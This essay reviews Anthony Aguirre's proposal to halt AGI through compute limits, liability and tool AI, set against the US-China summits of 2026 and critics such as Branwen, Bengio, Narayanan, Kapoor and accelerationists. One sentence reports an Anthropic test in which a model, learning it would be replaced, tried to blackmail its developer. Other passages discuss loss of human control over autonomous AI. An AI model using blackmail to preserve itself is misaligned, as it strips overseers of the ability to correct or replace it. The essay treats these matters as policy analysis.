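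IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* shows why limits on computing power might not be enforceable between rivals. It agrees with Aguirre that an American superintelligence that escaped control could disempower both the United States and China. But it also considers the case where the leading country keeps control, and a small lead could then grow into a decisive economic and military advantage. China has reason to fear both outcomes, which gives it a motive to stop the American project but not necessarily its own.

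Aguirre acknowledged in the July interview that the two governments do not yet share his view, and he called changing their minds his "job one". His favorite precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which worked because the United States and the Soviet Union both supported it. The treaty fits only half of his plan, because it helped the two powers keep nuclear weapons from others but let them keep their own. The harder half requires the leading powers to give something up themselves. For that, he mentions in a footnote that armies have chosen not to create cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, but the comparison is limited because nobody expected such soldiers to be worth trillions of dollars.

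What the United States and China would agree to also depends on what AGI does. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether AGI would change the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive capabilities in more hands. If it changes the nuclear balance, each country has a strong reason to get it first. If it mainly spreads destructive capabilities, the two have a common interest in keeping it from others, much as they do with nuclear weapons.

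The United States already restricts chip exports to slow Chinese AI companies, which makes trust harder. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that this aggressive approach risks conflict and undermines progress toward a global framework for AI safety. The criticism isn't about Aguirre's essay, but enforcing his limits would depend on the same few suppliers as the export restrictions. Chinese officials who have seen Washington use those suppliers against them could easily regard a chip lock governed by an American company as another export control. But the restrictions also give the United States something to trade. Scher and colleagues suggest offering access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and a supply of chips with locks might be worth more to China than no chips.

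### The summits of 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, but reports of the meetings mention no limits on computing power. They discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). In June, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) saw "little sign of an AI arms control agreement" between the United States and China.

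Trump and Xi met in Washington in September. CBS News headlined its report *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, described only a continued dialogue and a discussion of how the countries might notify each other of incidents. Xi called for AI to remain "under human control", while Trump intended to leave regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is". Xi's words are close to Aguirre's, but he did not commit China to a limit. Trump's position is a more direct problem for Aguirre's plan, which needs the United States to move first.

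The November meeting in Shenzhen produced a promise of "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said that he and Xi had also discussed superintelligence. But in September the White House had said that the leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" as the term for artificial intelligence in general, so they may have been discussing systems such as chatbots rather than superintelligence in Aguirre's sense.

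The most specific result concerned weapons. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how this would work. Even a strict version would still permit building AGI, as long as a person approved its military decisions. But the agreement does suggest that both leaders see some loss of control as a danger to themselves, which is the necessary starting point for Aguirre's argument from self-interest.

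The United States and China remained far apart on chips, which Aguirre's plan depends on. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) listed AI chips and export controls among the big unresolved disputes, and BigGo Finance reported that Washington had tightened its export restrictions just before the meeting.

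## Whether AI tools would be enough, and whether AGI should be stopped at all

Limits on computing power would be easier to enforce if few people wanted to break them, so Aguirre needs to show that AI tools can provide most of what people hope to get from AGI. Interviewers on two podcasts have pressed him on this directly, but most of the detailed objections are general arguments about tools, agents and the downsides of delay.

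### Greenberg's questions about control

In July 2025, on Clearer Thinking, Spencer Greenberg asked Aguirre why great intelligence would make a system hard to control, given that people can at least imagine a genie that obeys whoever owns the lamp. Aguirre pointed to speed, as he also does in "Control Inversion". To a person who thinks and moves a thousand times faster than everyone else, a one-minute wait for a reply would seem to last almost 17 hours. Even a loyal worker this fast, if told to invent a fusion reactor, would choose the reactor's size and design alone rather than wait for answers.

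Aguirre also called autonomy and control "almost antithetical", because autonomy means acting without human input and control requires that input. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) reports that Ben Shneiderman, who studies how people use computers, considers high automation compatible with strong human control. His example is the smartphone camera, which sets the focus and aperture while the user frames the picture. Shneiderman's argument is about automation in general, and the two men disagree less than it seems. Aguirre would call the camera a tool, because it needs the user's input for every photograph. It would be autonomous in his sense if it chose what to photograph without the user.

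Greenberg then suggested that more powerful models might be easier to control because they better understand what people want. Aguirre agreed that they would know more about people's wishes, but saw less reason to think they would care. He cited an Anthropic test in which a model that learned of a plan to replace it tried to blackmail the developer. He was more hopeful that models' ethics would become more coherent as the models improved, though he doubted that people could control what those ethics turned out to be.

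Aguirre gave a mixed answer to the question, raised in the episode notes, of whether anything that matters needs general intelligence. He wants developers to start with a problem and build the least general system that solves it, saying "You don't need Einstein to pick your recipes". He praised AlphaFold for solving a problem that scientists had failed to solve for decades. But he admitted that some abilities may require generality, since it would probably be hard to build a program that can write poetry but not essays.

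He also said that narrow training works where developers can measure success clearly. They can do this for protein folding, but much less so for managing a company or looking after a patient. Narrow tools are therefore a better substitute for AGI in parts of science than in ordinary work, where much of the commercial demand is.

Aguirre said his biggest fear was not a rogue superintelligence but an economy that already optimizes for simple targets, such as engagement and revenue, and would use AI to do so much more intensely. He then described war, the collapse of shared truth, mass surveillance and misuse by people who want to kill, and later said that not building AGI or superintelligence "solves all of these problems".

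This claim is too strong. An advertising company could pursue engagement with tools alone, and a police state could use them for surveillance. In *Engineering the future*, the chapter of Keep the Future Human on tools, Aguirre warns that tools could help criminals make chemical weapons, imitate people on a large scale, manipulate users and displace a great deal of labor. He thinks society can probably manage them, at least while they remain about as powerful as the best systems of March 2025, when he was writing. AI has become far more capable since then, so his reassurance doesn't cover the tools companies could build now.

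### Martineau's doubt and Laporte's comparison

Paris Martineau and Leo Laporte interviewed Aguirre about the essay in 2025 on "Intelligent Machines", a podcast from the TWiT network. TWiT's *Beyond Tool AI*, an AI-written, human-edited summary, records their main challenges.

Martineau doubted that technology companies could create superintelligence. Aguirre pointed to the enormous investment and to steady improvement on every measure, and put the chance of autonomous general intelligence at "nearly 100%" on the current path. The improvement has continued since the interview and is better evidence than the investment, which shows only how hard companies are trying.

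Laporte compared the situation to the Manhattan Project, whose scientists built an atomic bomb because they feared Nazi Germany would get one first. Aguirre replied that no such enemy is about to build a dangerous AI, and that "we could easily not build these things". Many people in Washington would name China as that enemy, and Aguirre's own plan lets the United States resume large training runs if other countries won't stop. He also told the hosts that people know how to refrain from building AGI but not how to control or align it. He is right about that, but it is much harder to know how to make everyone else refrain.

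### Why tools might lose to agents

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in the 2016 essay "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs" that people who set out to build tools will end up with agents. The argument is general and long predates Aguirre's proposal.

The economic part of the argument is that having a person approve every step slows a system down, so a competitor who removes that person wins. The other part is that learning well requires choosing which data to study, which calculations to run and which experiments to try. A system that can make these choices itself should learn more than one that waits for instructions, so even a customer who only wants good answers has a reason to prefer an agent.

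Driverless taxis illustrate the economic part. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) points out that they would be no use to the public if passengers had to specify every action, and that they can't consult anyone in the moment before a crash. It also agrees with Aguirre that autonomy reduces human control. But a driverless taxi is a narrow system, and Aguirre told Greenberg that autonomous vehicles need a different regime from strict liability. Taxis show that autonomy is valuable, but not that people need systems that are both autonomous and general.

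General tools are a harder case for Aguirre because customers can turn them into agents with extra software. Under his test, a system already counts as autonomous if this is easy to do. That closes a loophole, but it also means fewer systems qualify as tools. Once a general model matches human experts, its developer would have to show that nobody could easily turn it into an agent.

Greenberg suggested to Aguirre that companies are probably rushing to combine the three properties because they can make more money that way. Aguirre agreed. He said the cost of energy and computation pushes companies a little toward smaller, more specialized models, but market forces alone would not be enough. He relies on strict liability, with its safe harbor for tools, to change the incentive.

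Liability would lead developers to choose tools over agents only if the expected damages exceeded the extra profit. Suppose an agent earns its developer $10 billion a year more than a tool would, and has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster. The damages would have to exceed $1 trillion to make the tool the better choice, and few companies could pay that. Aguirre's proposals to hold executives personally liable and let courts halt dangerous projects matter because bankruptcy limits what a company can lose.

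In 2026, companies began selling personal agents to consumers, as one would expect from Branwen's argument. These sales are good evidence that people want systems that act for them when the law does nothing to discourage such systems, but they don't test Aguirre's plan, because no government has adopted his liability rules.

AI products can also fall between a tool and a fully independent agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes five levels, defined by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, and suggests certificates stating an agent's level of autonomy. A regulator could use these to apply Aguirre's test more precisely. But human approval may not give people much control. Greenberg imagined telling an agent to make money overnight and waking to find that it had done 20,000 things.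 Reviewing them at ten seconds each would take more than 55 hours.

### Scientist AI and AI Pathways

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a powerful alternative to agents in February 2025, the month before Aguirre published his essay. Their "Scientist AI" would have one component that generates theories to explain data and another that answers questions by weighing those theories. It would report probabilities and have no goals of its own. Bengio also wants to use it to estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, so that other software could block the action if that chance was too high.

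*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) recommends this kind of system and says it would provide the scientific benefits "without the existential risks". That is too confident, because a person could still act on a dangerous answer or connect the system to software that carries out its recommendations. The design also depends on the second part of Branwen's argument being wrong, or at least exaggerated, because a Scientist AI would have to learn as well as agents do without pursuing goals. It would do little for customers who want an AI to carry out tasks for them, such as booking flights.

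The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, explored a future with AI tools in AI Pathways, a pair of scenarios by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers. In the first scenario, powerful AI systems have limited agency. The second follows "d/acc", an approach that favors decentralized and defensive technologies. Aguirre was among 13 people who gave interviews or feedback for the first scenario, so that scenario is more a development of ideas like his than an independent test of them.

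Nearly all the experts interviewed preferred a future with AI tools, "at least for the near term", according to a passage that a reader quoted under Foresight Institute's launch post. This surprised the reader, whose own survey on the Effective Altruism Forum had found only one of 39 respondents voting to ban AI agents. A reply on behalf of the project said that people mostly saw tools as an interim solution that would leave AGI available later. The two results may not conflict, because the survey was tiny and implied a permanent ban. Aguirre also writes of closing the gates "at least for a while", so his position is closer to the experts' than to a permanent ban.

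Tools could also shorten the interim. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) argues that people and AI should do AI research together to reach superintelligence more safely. Its argument is general, but it shows a limit of Aguirre's category, because a research assistant under complete human control can still help its users build AGI. Choosing tools would therefore keep the gates closed only if the legal restrictions also held.

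### The cost of waiting

Accelerationists, who want faster AI development or at least no restraint on it, argue from technology's record. *The Case for Human Centered Acceleration* credits technology with longer lives, less poverty, wider access to knowledge and greater freedom, and expects AI to continue that record. Siefring's *The Most Pro-Human Position on Artificial Intelligence*, another general argument on the same website, takes fears about jobs and dignity seriously but asks whether being "pro-human" means slowing innovation until the risks are gone or shaping new tools as they arrive. Aguirre wants both to slow AGI and to shape tools.

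The harder objection is that people will die waiting for cures. Aguirre admits that cures would come later without AGI, but argues that if humanity waits until AGI is safe, "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards", whereas rushing could end everything. An accelerationist can reply that the people who die in the meantime will get none of those rewards.

The case for delaying AGI depends heavily on the size of the risk. About 60 million people die each year, a little over 0.7% of everyone alive. If AGI prevented all of those deaths as soon as it arrived, which is a very generous assumption for the accelerationists, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of AGI killing everyone by more than about 0.7 percentage points, counting only people alive today. The true threshold is lower because AGI would not prevent every death and AI tools would prevent some of them.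 It is much lower still if future generations count. For someone as worried as Aguirre, several years of delay would easily be worthwhile. But each additional year has to make AGI safer, so the case for waiting weakens if safety research stalls.

Other accelerationists say that nobody can choose to wait. *A path to human autonomy* quotes the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1993 that all advances in automation bring such a competitive advantage that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". The founders of Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI agents, developed the idea in their 2025 essay "The Future of AI Is Already Written". The founders, who include Matthew Barnett, the optimist about alignment, observe that isolated civilizations made many of the same basic inventions and that rival inventors often reach the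 same result at about the same time. They conclude that people have little say over which technologies arrive. They also predict that AI that replaces workers will outcompete AI that assists them, and they welcome this because they expect it to make people much richer and healthier. Neither Vinge nor Mechanize is replying to Aguirre.

Aguirre discussed the inevitability argument with Greenberg and found it unconvincing. His main example was germline engineering, or heritable changes to human genes, which he said "we just haven't done". That isn't quite true, because in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. A Chinese court later sent him to prison. The case partly supports Aguirre, since the taboo survived and no industry followed. But it also shows that a determined person can break a prohibition once, and a single violation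 would matter far more with a superintelligence than with two children. Aguirre replies that nobody could hide 100,000 advanced chips and a gigawatt of power in a basement, which is a good answer as long as AGI needs a cluster of that size.

Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, also reject the idea that AI has an internal logic that leads to full automation. They see full automation as one direction among several, and attribute its popularity to economic incentives and the culture of computer science. If they are right, Mechanize is wrong to treat the industry's current priorities as inevitable. But they want more research on AI that augments workers, which is a much weaker measure than a ban on AGI.

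The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its alarming 2025 forecast, takes a position between Aguirre and the accelerationists. Its researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down, and they propose delaying it until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Aguirre doesn't set a date. He would wait for proof of safety and, for superintelligence, an international agreement as well. Governments might find a fixed date easier to accept, but that date could arrive before anyone knew how to control the technology.

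### Resilience instead of restriction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise that superintelligence is imminent. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a general argument published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They think AI could transform society without being "a separate species" that people must contain.

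They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. Adoption takes decades, because organisations, laws and working habits have to change, and it is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They expect people to learn to control AI during that time, with the audits, monitoring, limited permissions and automatic cut-offs that engineers already use elsewhere. They also think that power comes from technology and institutions as well as intelligence, so people equipped with AI would not be helpless against it.

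Their argument depends mainly on slow adoption, so the rapid progress since they wrote does not refute it. The argument is weaker for an AI that its developer uses for research, because that AI could help build a much more capable successor before most hospitals or banks had adopted the original.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, meaning better defenses against cyberattacks, disease and other harms, whoever has access to AI. They think restrictions are difficult to enforce and would concentrate AI in a few companies, whose failures would then affect everyone. This is a serious objection to Aguirre's plan, since he wants strong restrictions on releasing powerful models for anyone to modify. He suggests spreading power in other ways, through government and nonprofit AI developers, payments to people whose data train AI, and public shareholdings in AI companies. He also favors some of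 the same defenses, including a national effort to rewrite software so that it is provably secure. Aguirre and his critics disagree about whether defenses could ever be enough because they have different expectations of how powerful AI will become.

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, responded to FLI's October 2025 statement on superintelligence by asking how anyone could prove a superintelligence safe without building one. He argued that governments would have to authorize some institution to build it, and that this institution would hold a dangerous monopoly. Later that year Ball debated a ban with Max Tegmark on the podcast Doom Debates, where Tegmark compared AI to medicines, which companies must show are safe before selling them.

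Ball was not responding to Aguirre's essay, and his point about monopoly applies less to its rules for AGI, since any company could apply for approval. It does apply above the compute caps, where only an international agreement could permit development. His point about proof applies to the AGI rules as well. Drug companies can test a medicine on a few volunteers, but a developer seeking approval to train an AGI would have to argue from theory and from weaker systems.

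### "A Better Path for AI"

In May 2026 Aguirre extended his case in "A Better Path for AI", a series of essays. The Future of Life Institute released an interview with him about it on 11 May. He now describes four races, for attention, attachment, automation and superintelligence, and argues that all of them concentrate power and weaken people's control over their own lives. He had begun to make this connection in a talk that the G20 Interfaith Forum's blog reported under the title Keep the Future Human. In that talk, he described the race to AGI as a race to replace human work.

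The change makes Aguirre's case less dependent on superintelligence. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor can still object to a company that keeps lonely people attached to its chatbot for profit. The change also moves the economic harms that Aguirre told Greenberg he feared most to the center of his argument.

His policies have changed less. Donline (2026), a blog by a supporter of the Pro-Human AI Declaration, reposted what appears to be the launch announcement, which lists a framework linking autonomy to responsibility, oversight that increases with risk, limits on compute and a vision of Tool AI. The first three closely resemble his 2025 measures on liability, licensing and compute. The Future of Life Institute (2025) had already recommended risk tiers based on autonomy, generality and intelligence in an explainer for the February 2025 AI Action Summit, citing the American classification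 of drugs as a model.

The framework for autonomy and responsibility is the closest thing to an answer to Branwen. It is supposed to create "market incentives for controllable tools over autonomous agents", which implies that the market now favors agents. Yet the announcement also calls tools "economically competitive". Both claims can be true if tools would outcompete agents once companies had to pay for the harm their agents cause, but Aguirre needs evidence of how large those costs are to show that tools would win.

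The declaration behind the series is less strict about agents than the 2025 essay. According to Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, people should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". Highly autonomous systems that are not obviously controllable would need independent review before development, and no system could be designed in a way that lets it replicate or improve itself without people. A personal agent with a reliable off-switch could probably meet these conditions. This makes the program easier to reconcile with what consumers are buying, though it gives up some of the essay's preference for systems that wait for instructions.

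The announcement responds to accelerationists by promising to leave "beneficial AI development wide open". This addresses their fear of losing useful products, but it doesn't estimate how much later cures would arrive or how many people would die because of the delay. The four parts also offer no new reply to Mechanize's claim that automation is inevitable, beyond the hope that governments will cooperate.

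Aguirre has since turned to the legal status of AI. On 2 December 2026, the Future of Life Institute released another interview with him, titled *Give AI Rights, Lose Control Forever*. The title suggests a firm reply to people such as Emmett Shear, who worry that a machine treated as a tool might turn out to be a being.
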